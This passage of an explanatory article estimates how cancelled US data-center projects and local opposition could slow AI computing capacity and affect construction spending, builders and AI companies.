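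If developers would have built all 4.7 GW canceled in 2025 and replaced none of it, the national loss would equal about a fifth of the capacity that SynMax expects to open in 2027. If half would have failed anyway and developers moved half of the rest elsewhere, the loss would be about 1.2 GW, or 5% of that capacity. Those proportions are guesses, but the smaller loss is more realistic. Cancellations rose again in 2026, so the effect on later years could be larger.

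### What would a slowdown mean for AI and the economy?

AI companies use computing power to train models, run experiments and serve customers. If construction slowed, their existing data centers would have to meet growing demand for all three. A company short of capacity might run fewer experiments, release models later or raise prices. Companies that already controlled land with an electricity supply would gain an advantage over newer rivals.

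Better software could make up for some of the missing capacity. Fitzgerald reports that Meta, for example, expects to make its AI system Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. A delay of a few months at some sites would probably slow AI research only slightly. A national shortage lasting several years would be more serious, because companies can use greater efficiency to run more experiments as well as to save money.

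Local opposition would have a modest direct effect on total construction spending. In autumn 2026, data centers made up about 5% of all American construction spending. If opposition reduced data center construction by a tenth, total spending would fall by about $10.5 billion a year, or roughly 0.5%. Companies would also buy fewer servers and chips, which can cost more than the buildings.

A slowdown would affect builders more than the average worker, because data center construction is growing while much other construction is not. *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (Obando, 2026) quotes Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, describing other projects as "being held back." Some electricians and equipment could move to those other projects, which would reduce the loss. The larger economic risk is a fall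 in share prices if investors decided that AI companies could no longer expand as planned, though local refusals alone are unlikely to cause such a fall.
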